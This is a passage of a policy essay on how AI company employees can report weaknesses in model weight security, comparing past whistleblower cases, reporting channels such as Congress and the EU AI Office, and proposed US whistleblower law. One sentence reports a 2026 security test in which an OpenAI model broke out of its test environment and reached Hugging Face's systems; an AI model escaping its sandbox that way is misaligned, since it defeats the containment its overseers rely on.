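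The NRC saw the video on 19 September and sent a special inspection team, which confirmed that ten guards had been inattentive. Supervisors couldn't make surprise checks on the staging area because the guards kept it locked, and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside. Exelon ended Wackenhut's contract and took over the guarding. In January 2009 the NRC proposed a $65,000 penalty, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*.

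The guard who made the video soon lost his anonymity. By 18 September, several colleagues had told Exelon's investigators who they thought had filmed them. When the investigators confronted him, he ended the interview and said he would answer questions only with the NRC present.

A better inquiry in the spring might not have found that guards were sleeping. The NRC doubted that it would have in *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), because the former manager had warned that guards knew how to avoid detection. Even when federal inspectors questioned them after the video, guards denied knowing of any sleeping. Exelon interviewed nearly the whole guard force that autumn, and its preliminary findings relied heavily on the recordings.

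However, the former manager told the inspector general that if the NRC had called him, he could have named guards willing to confirm his account. The NRC didn't call because he had asked it not to contact him, so he shares some of the responsibility. An insider who wants to stay anonymous can avoid this problem by giving the recipient a safe way to ask questions, perhaps through a lawyer.

### How the regulator changed its rules

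When the warning arrived, the NRC's rules required staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to operators, except those against an operator's own management. The inspector general concluded that two of the three Peach Bottom allegations fell under this exception. The NRC's own review was less critical, finding that staff had followed the procedure for two of the allegations but should have checked Exelon's answer more thoroughly on the third, which alleged that managers knew and did too little.

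The NRC issued interim guidance at the end of 2008. NRC's *Allegation Program Enhancements*, a set of slides for a public meeting, covers when to contact people who have asked not to be contacted, when to ask an operator for information, what to include in the request, and how to examine the reply. The NRC then added lessons from the case to its permanent rules, *Management of Allegations* (2010).

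In comments on the interim guidance, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2009) went further, proposing that the NRC refer "as few allegations as possible" to operators, while still involving them when there was an immediate danger. POGO acknowledged that the NRC would need more staff. Investigating every allegation itself would have been a lot of work for the NRC, which had historically asked operators for information in about 40% of cases. One of its four regional offices held around 350 meetings on allegations in 2007.

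The NRC kept referrals but added checks. Under its *Management of Allegations* (2024), the agency still asks operators for information whenever possible and appropriate. But managers must tell inspectors about open allegations at the plants they visit, which nobody had done systematically at Peach Bottom. If an allegation of deliberate wrongdoing is too vague, staff should first try to get more detail from the person who made it. If they know who the complainant is, they should also normally tell that person within 30 days whether they are considering a request to the operator, which gives the complainant a chance to object.

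Conditions for guards improved too. Peter Stockton, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, said that operators were hiring more guards and that overtime was no longer a significant problem at the plants where he had contacts. But he blamed the problems at Peach Bottom mainly on management, which new limits on working hours wouldn't fix (Stockton (2009), in *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar*).

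### Airport tests before and after September 2001

In 1995, Bogdan Dzakovic joined the Federal Aviation Administration's Red Team, a group of four to eight agents who secretly tested airport security by imitating terrorists. The agency's field offices ran easier tests because the results could lead to fines and airlines expected standard conditions. They placed fake bombs where X-ray operators could easily see them, while Red Team agents hid theirs among other items. Dzakovic told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that his team had breached security up to 90% of the time (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003). At one European airport in 1996, the team got all 31 of its fake bombs through checked-bag screening.

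By his account, Dzakovic tried almost every official channel before the attacks. He reported through his managers and in 1998 sent a memo to the head of the agency, who didn't acknowledge it. The Transportation Secretary replied but didn't follow up. Dzakovic and a former colleague then went to the Transportation Department's inspector general, where a senior official said politics between the two offices prevented any action. Congressional auditors were concerned but said they had no authority to act. Members of Congress who oversaw aviation security received the same documents and, he said, did nothing.

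Dzakovic filed a disclosure with the Office of Special Counsel about a month after the attacks. In February 2002 the Special Counsel referred it to the Transportation Secretary, who passed it to the inspector general's office that Dzakovic had already approached. After an investigation of more than six months, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) confirmed that the Red Team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and that the agency had neither tracked whether anyone fixed the weaknesses nor achieved lasting improvement. The inspector general's staff had also run secret airport tests after the attacks and found an alarming number of failures.

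The investigators didn't find that managers had deliberately hidden the results. Dzakovic alleged, for example, that his manager had ordered the team to warn local officials before testing bomb-detection machines, to make the machines look better. The manager said he wanted to avoid wasted trips to machines that weren't working. The investigators compared results from before and after the order and found a slightly higher failure rate afterwards, which doesn't fit a successful cover-up. Dzakovic objected that the comparison proved little because most agents had ignored the order.

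The investigators found that officials had trained the screeners at the European airport and pressed the foreign government for better security, but hadn't told the Red Team. Dzakovic had reasonably assumed from the silence that nobody had acted. An AI company employee could make the same mistake if a repair is kept secret. The company could prevent this by telling the person who reported the gap about the repair.

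In her March 2003 letter to the president, Special Counsel Elaine Kaplan accepted the main findings but rejected the department's answer on accountability, because the department didn't name the responsible managers or explain how they had been held accountable (Office of Special Counsel, 2003). She also thought the distinction between a cover-up and gross neglect mattered less than the harm to aviation security.

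The investigators left "sensitive security information" out of their report. The government later used this unclassified category against the air marshal Robert MacLean. The Special Counsel also withheld much of a letter describing the new tests. Dzakovic complained that officials were still using secrecy to hide the agency's failures. Some of the secrecy was reasonable, because the letter explained how the government would choose airports to test, but the government could have told the public whether anyone had lost a job without revealing those details.

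By then the September 11 attacks had led Congress to move airport screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, which promised to track every recommendation from its own secret tests. It's unclear whether acting on the Red Team's findings would have prevented the attacks. The hijackers seem to have relied mainly on short knives, some of which the rules then allowed on board.

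The new agency did not give Dzakovic a role in its testing programme. He said he spent much of 2002 punching holes in paper and assembling folders for new employees. His retaliation complaint was still open when Kaplan wrote to the president. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, whose lawyers represented Dzakovic, told the Reporters Committee that Dzakovic's story was typical.

### Peiter Zatko's disclosure about Twitter

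Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020, after intruders tricked employees and took over famous users' accounts. He told executives that too many employees could reach sensitive systems and that the company kept too few records of what they did there. In January 2022 he objected that executives had misled directors about the company's security. Twitter fired him that month, citing poor leadership and performance.

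In July 2022 the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid sent the government a disclosure from Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. He alleged that about half of Twitter's staff had access to sensitive internal systems, that the company had misled regulators about its security, and that the Indian government had forced it to hire a government agent. The Washington Post reported that different recipients got different parts of the disclosure.

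| Recipient | What they received |
|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission, Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department | The complaint and supporting documents |
| The Justice Department's National Security Division and the Senate intelligence committee | Supporting information about the alleged Indian agent |
| Other congressional committees | A redacted version of the 84-page complaint |
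| The public | The redacted version, which a congressional aide had given to the Post |

The redacted version reached the press in August, within two months of the filing. Splitting the material worked as a summary and annex should, because the version that leaked was the safer one. It still described several kinds of weakness, which could have helped someone plan an attack, but the evidence about the alleged spy stayed with counterintelligence investigators.

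Twitter called the disclosure inaccurate and said it lacked important context. Zatko repeated his main allegations to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2022. Elon Musk's lawyers cited them while he was trying to back out of buying the company, but he completed the purchase that October. Musk then dismissed much of the staff, and no regulator appears to have published a ruling on Zatko's central claims, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the company fixed.

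Zatko fared better than most people who report weak security. The Wall Street Journal reported that shortly before he filed the disclosure, Twitter agreed to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation, under an agreement that still let him speak to Congress and make whistleblower complaints. He later took senior technical jobs in the federal government. He was already famous in his field, so a junior engineer at an AI company couldn't count on the same treatment.

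### Data at the labour board and Social Security

Daniel Berulis worked on computer systems at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers, workers and unions. Its files include the names of union organisers and confidential business information. In April 2025 he told the Senate intelligence committee and the Office of Special Counsel that staff from the cost-cutting programme DOGE had received extremely broad access to the board's systems in March. He said he then saw an unusual amount of data leave the network. He also reported attempts to log in from a Russian internet address using the correct password for a newly created account. The system blocked these attempts because of the location.

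Berulis first raised the matter inside the labour board. He said that his team had prepared to ask the government's cybersecurity agency for help, but someone told them to drop it. The board told NPR that DOGE had neither requested nor received access, and that its own inquiry had found no breach. His lawyers released a sworn statement with a lot of technical evidence, so outside experts could examine his reasoning, but any intruder could also learn what he had noticed. According to his lawyer, while Berulis was preparing the disclosure, someone taped a threatening note to his door, along with photographs of him apparently taken by a drone.

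Charles Borges was the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration. In August 2025 he told the Office of Special Counsel and congressional committees that DOGE staff had put a copy of a database covering more than 300 million people in a cloud system without independent security checks. The database included names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which criminals could use to impersonate people. Borges had asked colleagues and superiors about the copy and hadn't received satisfactory answers. His lawyers at the Government Accountability Project published the complaint, which described the missing safeguards but didn't give anyone a way into the system.

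The agency replied that the data was in a secure system cut off from the internet and that it knew of no breach. Borges resigned within days, saying the agency had made it impossible for him to do his job. In September 2025, Democratic staff of a Senate committee reported that the agency, in its own risk assessment, had estimated a 35% to 65% chance of a breach with catastrophic effects. In January 2026, the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through an outside server that the agency hadn't approved. Borges had described a different system, so this disclosure doesn't confirm his complaint, but it makes the agency's reassurances less convincing.

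There seems to be no public record that the Special Counsel referred either complaint back or that an independent investigator settled either dispute. In each case, the agency accused of poor security has so far given the main official response.

### Did referring the report back help or harm?

| Case | Outside recipients | Referred back? | Was the gap closed? | What happened to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
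| Levernier | Special Counsel | Yes, to the Energy Department | Partly, apparently through outside pressure | Lost his clearance |
| Peach Bottom, March 2007 | NRC | Yes, to the operator | No | The NRC kept his name from the operator |
| Peach Bottom, September 2007 | A television reporter, then the NRC | Yes, while the NRC investigated too | Yes | Colleagues named him to the operator |
| Dzakovic | Inspector general, auditors and Congress, then the Special Counsel | Yes, to the Transportation Department | After the attacks, a new agency took over | Says he got menial work |
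| Zatko | Regulators, Justice Department and Congress | No public record | Unknown | Twitter had already fired him; later worked in government |
| Berulis | Special Counsel and Senate intelligence committee | No public record | Unknown; the agency denied a breach | Received a threatening note |
| Borges | Special Counsel and congressional committees | No public record | Unknown; the agency said the data was secure | Resigned |

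Peach Bottom is the best comparison because the NRC referred much the same complaint to Exelon twice. In April it asked Exelon whether there was a problem and later accepted the company's answer, and the guards went on sleeping for months. In September it told Exelon again, but also sent its own inspectors and obtained the video. Exelon then acted quickly. The second referral helped fix the problem, but Exelon's interviews also exposed the guard who had made the video.

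The Energy Department also judged whether Levernier was right, and Bloch couldn't check its answer himself. Dzakovic's referral produced a better investigation, probably because the inspector general's staff didn't run the Red Team, could read its files and had tested airports themselves. But the same office had failed to act before the attacks, when Dzakovic says he brought it his concerns and nobody above it had ordered an investigation.

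The Special Counsel can still object when an agency clears itself, but an objection doesn't fix the problem. In a January 2025 review of MacLean's later allegations about aviation security, the Office of Special Counsel questioned some of the agencies' conclusions. In a more recent aviation case unrelated to security gaps, the office rejected the agency's finding that a complaint was unsubstantiated.

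These cases probably make referring complaints to the operator look worse than it is. When an operator receives a complaint, finds the fault and fixes it, few people usually hear about it. NRC managers told their inspector general that operators had sometimes confirmed reports of inattentive guards. Microsoft's handling of Andrew Harris's warnings also shows that an organisation can dismiss a detailed complaint that no outside official referred to it.

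On this evidence, referring a report to the accused organisation does most harm when that organisation is the only one checking the facts, and it helps when someone independent already has evidence and keeps watching. An AI company has to learn about a gap in its weight security eventually, because nobody else can close it. If the gap has been open for months and managers deny it, an outside investigator should get the access records before the company knows which ones matter. If a thief could use the gap today, the investigator should tell the company at once and ask for the records in the same call.

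## Whether outside recipients can keep a report secret and understand it

An outside official can help with a gap in model weight security only if the insider can describe it without exposing it further. The recipient needs a secure way to receive the report, cleared or vetted staff, enough technical knowledge to judge the problem, and ideally the power to order a fix. The American bodies that are best at keeping secrets mostly can't give orders to private companies.

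| Recipient | Secure intake | Cleared or vetted staff | Technical knowledge | Power to order a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Secure rooms, by appointment | Yes | Espionage, more than AI | No, but they can subpoena |
| Other congressional offices | Encrypted forms or Signal in some; often email | Few | Varies | No, but committees can subpoena |
| Commerce Department's AI centre | No advertised route for insiders | Not clear | Strong on AI | No |
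| National Security Agency | No advertised route for AI company staff | Yes | Strong on computer security | No |
| FBI | Public tip form; meetings at field offices | Yes | Strong on spying and theft | No, but it can investigate crimes |
| Federal Trade Commission | Public complaint form | Vetted, mostly uncleared | Some, mainly on consumer data | Yes, in some cases |
| California's attorney general | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear | Can sue for penalties |
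| EU AI Office | Encrypted inbox | Three designated staff | Strong | Yes, under the EU's AI Act |

### The intelligence committees

The House and Senate intelligence committees work in secure rooms with cleared staff and are used to hearing from insiders. The Intercept (2016) reported that the House committee received dozens of whistleblower complaints a year, some from people who approached it directly.

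The House and Senate committees also control who sees a secret after they receive it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), the chair of the House committee consults the senior member of the other party before showing classified material to a representative outside the committee. The chair can allow full or partial access, offer only a briefing, or refuse. When the Senate committee shares classified material, its security director records what it sent and who received it.

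An insider whose information is only a trade secret can ask the committees to handle it the same way, but Congress wrote these rules for classified information. The oath of secrecy that every representative and House employee must take before seeing classified information covers nothing else, so it wouldn't stop a staffer from repeating where an AI company's security is weak.

### Ordinary offices and ordinary email

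Most members of Congress are not on an intelligence committee. Each representative can have at most two cleared staff, and neither can access compartmented information, the kind at issue in the 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. Senators can have two, or three if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services. Nobody may discuss anything above Secret in a senator's personal office.

Trade secrets are easier to send to Congress. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* says that Congress can receive, keep and use them without restriction, although the person who reveals them may face restrictions. House rules forbid offices from publishing a whistleblower's identity without written consent, with some exceptions, and require extra security for information given in confidence. In practice, whether a technical detail stays secret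 depends on how the staffer who opens the message handles it.

That message is often an ordinary email. The Senate Commerce Committee, which handles many AI bills, asks whistleblowers to email its chairman or the senior member of the other party. The House Select Committee on China takes tips by email but tells people not to send classified information "or other information barred from release." A confidentiality agreement may bar the release of what an AI company employee wants to report, so a first email should say very little.

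*2025 Annual Report*, by Devine, Jones and colleagues, describes three encrypted contact methods that became available to House offices that year: the messaging app Signal, a web form for members' sites, and another form for committees. Each office decides whether to use them. The report doesn't give the number of offices that do, but the internal page describing the tools received only a little over 500 visits between May and December.

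Many congressional offices may not expect whistleblowers. In *Congress Should Lay Out the Welcome Mat for Whistleblowers*, Milko and Eoyang surveyed nearly 200 websites, mostly those of members on national security committees, and found only ten offices that invited whistleblowers to contact them. The survey predates the new forms, so the number has probably risen.

The House Oversight Democrats' *Report Potential Wrongdoing* page recommends Signal as the most secure way to reach them, though not for classified material. It also warns that Republican staff won't see what people send, so someone who contacts only the minority party may reach people who can't issue a subpoena. Signal protects messages in transit, but not on a hacked phone or when someone adds the wrong person to a conversation, as an official did before the air strikes in Yemen.

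### Asking for a secure meeting

An employee without a clearance can ask for a secure meeting in a message that would be of little use to a thief:

> I work for an AI company and want to report a weakness in how it protects its models. Some of the details could help a thief, so I would like to give them in person to cleared staff, in a secure room. I don't have a clearance. I have not attached any documents.

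The office can then ask the Office of House Security or the Office of Senate Security for a room. The Office of House Security can also arrange a sweep for listening devices, with help from the Capitol Police. Someone without a clearance can usually enter a secure room with an escort, once staff have put away any classified papers. The staff can hear everything the employee knows, but they can't share classified facts in return, such as whether a foreign service has already tried to reach the same system.

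If an office refuses to book a secure room for a trade secret, the employee could suggest meeting in person without phones or laptops, which would still be much safer than email.

If some of the information may be classified, the message should say so, leave that information out, and ask for instructions. Lawyers for the 2025 complainant wrote to the intelligence committees this way. Whistleblower Aid emailed its letter, *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026), to the committees' four leaders, although the complaint itself was too sensitive to email.

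The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds can't accept complaints, but it gives guidance to both whistleblowers and congressional offices. It tells whistleblowers to start with a short summary and a timeline, and to agree with the congressional office on how it may use their evidence. It also advises them not to send documents at first, but to give Congress a list of documents it can request, as the restricted annex in the engineer's example does.

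The whistleblower office gives congressional staff similar advice. They should first ask the whistleblower for a summary and find out how they learned of the problem, avoid asking for documents, and get the whistleblower's consent before acting. A staffer who called an AI company to ask about a particular access review could easily reveal who had complained, because so few employees would know about the review.

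None of this obliges a congressional office to act. The whistleblower office warns that congressional offices have "far more work than bandwidth," and a complaint about account permissions may not look urgent to a staffer who handles several other subjects.

### Federal agencies

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) probably understands AI models better than any other civilian agency. It tests them under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in one of OpenAI's products and that the company had fixed them within one business day. But CAISI has no advertised route for employees with complaints about their own company. It also isn't a regulator, so while it could raise a problem with a company that wanted its help, a company that had decided to ignore the problem could ignore CAISI too.

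The NSA has staff with security clearances, secure rooms and some of the government's best computer security experts. Its AI Security Center works with companies to protect AI systems. But the NSA doesn't appear to invite AI company employees to report their employers, and its inspector general takes complaints about the NSA itself. The agency also has no general power to tell a private company how to store its model weights.

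Anyone can send the FBI a tip online or contact a field office, and the bureau investigates both espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It will probably be more interested in a suspicion that someone is stealing weights than in a report that too many accounts have access to them, because weak security is not usually a crime. Since the online form is meant for tips of every kind, an employee whose report contains details an attacker could use would do better to ask a field office for a meeting with a counterintelligence agent.

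The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead customers about security or fail to take reasonable care of their data, and its orders often require a company to run a proper security programme. Peiter Zatko's complaint about Twitter suited the FTC well because the company was already under such an order. A complaint about model weights would be harder to make, since the weights belong to the company and not its customers. An employee would have a stronger argument if the company had made false public claims about how it protects the weights.

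The FTC's public complaint form is a poor place for the details because the agency puts consumer reports into a database that more than 2,000 law enforcement users can search. That access helps investigators connect frauds in different states, but it is too broad for details that belong in a restricted annex.

The Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General has a proper process for receiving secrets. Its *Classified Complaints* page tells people with Top Secret information to use a classified network or arrange a courier, and not to send it by post. They can also call an ordinary phone number to set up a conversation on a secure line. Most AI company employees can't access the classified network, but they could make that call without mentioning the secret. The office would still need a reason to investigate, such as a DoD contract with the company.

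### California

Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, employees can report certain dangers to the attorney general, and the Office of Emergency Services runs a system through which companies and the public report serious AI incidents.

The incident system is a poor fit for reporting a security gap. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a weakness that nobody has exploited doesn't qualify.

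The attorney general is more useful. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty is small for a large developer, but a lawsuit would also force the company to explain itself.

SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, which is an important protection for details an attacker could exploit. It's less clear who in the attorney general's office would read the reports or where staff would store them. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (November 2025) described California's channel as still to come, and the state seems to have published little about the channel's security since then. The attorney general's first yearly figures on employees' reports aren't due until 2027,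 so nobody outside the office can yet tell how many people have used the channel.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people with a professional connection to a provider can use it anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets officials ask questions without learning who the person is. Such an inbox might have helped at Peach Bottom, where the former manager had asked the regulator not to contact him. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, notes that shareholders and members of management bodies can use the tool, as well as employees and contractors.

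According to AIWI, three designated staff receive all reports and need the sender's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give results normally within three months, or six at most. People who work outside the EU can also use the tool. AIWI helped draft the policies and admits it can't check how well they work in practice.

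The office has more technical staff than most recipients. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes a commissioner as saying that more than 40 people work in the office's AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. The team is still small for the number of companies it oversees.

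The AI Office also has enforcement powers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately against theft and intrusion. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require a company to comply, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also interview a company's staff. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It doesn't appear to have ordered any company to fix its weight security so far.

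In principle, the EU tool is the best match for a complaint about weights that contains no classified information. Using it still means sending details of an American company's weakness to a foreign authority, which the company and the US government may both dislike. Spies who want the weights would also be interested in the AI Office's files. An American employee should leave the location out of the first message and wait to see what the officials need. Classified information shouldn't be sent to Brussels.

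The Commission has apparently not published how many people have used the tool. AI CERTs' *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a training company's article and not a strong source, found no figures in early 2026. According to the article, a similar tool for digital markets received 20 reports in 2024. A similar number for the AI tool is plausible, but only a guess.

### What a lawyer can and can't read

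A lawyer can write to a recipient without naming the client, check a summary for anything that should stay secret, and pass on questions. AIWI recommends speaking to a lawyer before using even the EU tool, and will connect insiders with lawyers who work for free. Few lawyers know how an AI company stores its weights, so AIWI also offers them help from technical experts.

The lawyer seldom needs the details an attacker could exploit. To advise on where to send the engineer's complaint, a lawyer has to know that the company broke its own access policy and that a manager has known since January, but not the name of the system. Leaving the name out is also safer, because law firms hold so many clients' secrets that they are attractive targets for hackers.

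Classified information causes a bigger problem, because a client can't show it to a lawyer without the government's permission. Andrew Bakaj, who represented the 2025 complainant, was eligible for Top Secret information but still had no permission to read the complaint.

Bakaj could still do a lot without seeing the intelligence, because the argument with Gabbard's office was mostly about dates, deadlines and who owed whom instructions. Whistleblower Aid (2026) told Gabbard's lawyers that neither the client nor counsel would take part in any briefing, even an unclassified one, before getting guidance and authorisation. But when Gabbard said the client had put too much sensitive material in the form, Bakaj had to rely on the client's account of what was in it.

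### Asking an expert through Third Opinion

AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for insiders who aren't sure that a gap is serious and can't ask a colleague. As Ganz and Koch describe it, the insider asks a question anonymously on a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI together choose independent experts, who give their opinion.

Most of the work is in the wording. The engineer who found more than 300 accounts with access to the weights might ask:

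> A company limits how many accounts can read its sensitive files, and a review finds that several times that number have access. How serious is this if a second person has to approve every copy?

The question doesn't mention model weights or give a company, system or exact number. An expert could still explain when a second approval is a real safeguard and when an intruder could get round it. The engineer might learn that the problem is minor and avoid an unnecessary complaint and its risks. If the answer is worrying, the engineer can explain the problem more clearly in the summary.

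Choosing the experts jointly should help the insider avoid someone who works for the same employer or a competitor. But the experts can't check the facts, and a well-connected expert might recognize the company from a question about an unusual system. Third Opinion also can't help much with gaps that are too specific to describe without confidential information, and it has no power to make a company fix anything.

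### Proposals to fill the gaps

Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI complaints, such as attorneys general and California's Office of Emergency Services, to have technical experts on staff or readily available. They also ask agencies to accept anonymous reports, keep them confidential, acknowledge them within a fixed time, and publish figures on how many they receive and what happens to them.

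These requests are sensible, and technical expertise would probably make the most difference. An official who doesn't understand a report has to ask someone who does, most obviously the company. That would often turn an outside complaint into a referral back to the company, with the problems seen at Peach Bottom. Agencies would need to be careful with the figures they publish, because an agency that received two reports in a year could reveal who wrote one of them by describing the outcomes.

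Their guide doesn't mention secure rooms or cleared staff. Most AI complaints don't need either, but a complaint about weight security may. A state office could solve this fairly cheaply by borrowing a secure room and a cleared expert from a federal agency when such a complaint arrives.

A separate proposal would let companies share information about AI security risks without breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted it in July 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). The risks it lists include theft by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and unauthorised access, which explicitly covers copying model weights.

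A company would have to share the information in good faith and only for security purposes, and the company receiving it would need internal controls to prevent other uses. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had met these conditions. The amendment would also let them agree to delay or limit a model for security reasons if they first told the US attorney general in writing. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table," which means senators could bring it up later but hadn't added it to the bill.

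The amendment could help when several companies share a weakness, as they might if they all bought the business software that Cathedral used to get into Anthropic. An employee's internal report could then protect more than one company's weights. But the amendment would also send the exploitable detail to more readers, and it leaves each company to decide what counts as reasonable controls.

The amendment would do little for an employee whose company won't listen. Antitrust law doesn't stop an engineer from telling an outsider about a weakness, and the amendment doesn't set up a government office to receive the report or override a confidentiality agreement. It exempts only the notices about delaying or limiting models from public records requests, so an agency that received a description of a company's weak system would have to rely on existing exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

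## What the law protects when an AI company employee reports a gap

The engineer who discovered that more than 300 accounts could read a model's weights had found a breach of company policy, but perhaps not of any law. No general American statute requires a company to guard its own model weights. A company is more likely to have broken the law if it loses other people's data, misleads investors or breaks a government contract.

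Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. California's general whistleblower statute has this limit, and Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, call it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. They imagine a company that releases a model capable of devastating cyberattacks, with safeguards its own staff think are easy to get round. An inventive prosecutor might find a crime in that after a disaster, but an employee who told a government agency beforehand couldn't be sure of any protection.

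Sayidali and colleagues cite a 2026 security test in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government of that risk.

Some American laws protect reports of danger as well as illegality. Railway workers can report hazardous security conditions, and federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, as Robert MacLean did. An employee of an AI company may also be able to connect a gap to a law that already applies. For example, if executives tell investors that the weights are secure when they know otherwise, a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission could qualify for protection under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

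### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect reports of weak security even if the weakness wasn't illegal. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, defines an "AI security vulnerability" as any security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. An employee wouldn't have to show that anything had been stolen or how much harm a theft would do.

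The technology must be comparable to or better than the state of the art at the time. The weights of a company's newest model would qualify, but those of a two-year-old model might not, even if a thief could still do harm with them. Algorithmic secrets are less clearly covered. Bullock and Arnold read the bill as covering them, but its definition of the technology refers to systems such as software, applications and tools. Training code fits that description better than an unwritten research idea does.

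The bill also protects reports of "AI violations", which include breaches of federal law and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin would add breaches of a company's own safety and security protocols. That would help someone reporting rushed safety tests, but it would make little difference to the engineer, because 260 unauthorised accounts are already a lapse in security.

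Current and former employees and independent contractors could all use the bill. They could report to:

- the attorney general, or any regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer whom they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem.

Employees wouldn't have to report to the company first. The wording leaves some doubt about whether reports to board members are protected, since an outside director doesn't obviously "work for" the company. This is a realistic problem, because Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent his security memo to two or so directors. Congress could solve it by adding directors to the list of recipients.

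An employee who turned out to be wrong would still be protected if their belief was reasonable. Sincerity alone wouldn't be enough, although Luskin describes the test as good faith. The engineer's belief should easily count as reasonable because an access review shows the number of accounts, but a belief based on a rumour might not.

### Remedies for retaliation

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures borrowed from the law that protects airline workers. Those procedures normally allow only 90 days to file. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This test is fairly favourable to employees, because companies can nearly always find some other reason for a dismissal, and naming one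 isn't enough.

If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The 180-day limit applies only to the retaliation case, and the bill sets no deadline for a regulator to look into the gap.

An employee who wins their claim would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill doesn't specify whether lost pay includes equity. For an engineer on the median Anthropic pay that Ganz and Koch cite, twice the lost pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million with equity and roughly half that without it. A company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement or an arbitration clause to take these rights away.

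### No rule for exploitable detail

The U.S. Senate bill has no rule about how to handle the details of a security gap. An employee could email the restricted annex to all 535 members of Congress and apparently have the same protection as one who asked to share it in a secure room. The bill doesn't require recipients to keep the details secret either. Intelligence staff, by contrast, must get security guidance before they take a complaint directly to the intelligence committees.

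The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. A company could argue that a report wasn't lawful if it contained classified information and went to someone without a clearance. It could try the same argument about trade secrets.

A retaliation case could also expose the gap. The Labor Department would have to notify everyone named in the complaint, and federal trials are normally public. The employee would need to describe the report without repeating the annex, or ask the court to seal any details taken from it.

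Congress could protect only employees who took reasonable care with the details of a weakness, but companies would then argue in every case that the employee had been careless. It would probably be better to require recipients to provide a secure way to submit reports and to limit who can read them.

The bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press or to watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold think the limits on recipients are sensible, because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. For weight security, they are probably right about the annex. Excluding a one-sentence warning with no exploitable detail is harder to justify, but the bill treats the two alike.

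### The bill's prospects in December 2026

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. According to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill. As of April 2026, congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* recorded no progress on the bill since its introduction. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

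Its best chance before then is the annual defence bill. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment, SA 6115, on 24 June 2026. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate ordered it to lie on the table, as it later did with the antitrust amendment. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them.

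It's unclear whether the final defence bill will include the amendment. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add tighter chip export controls to the same bill. If the amendment fails, supporters will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers and seem eager to investigate AI companies.

### The Great American AI Act

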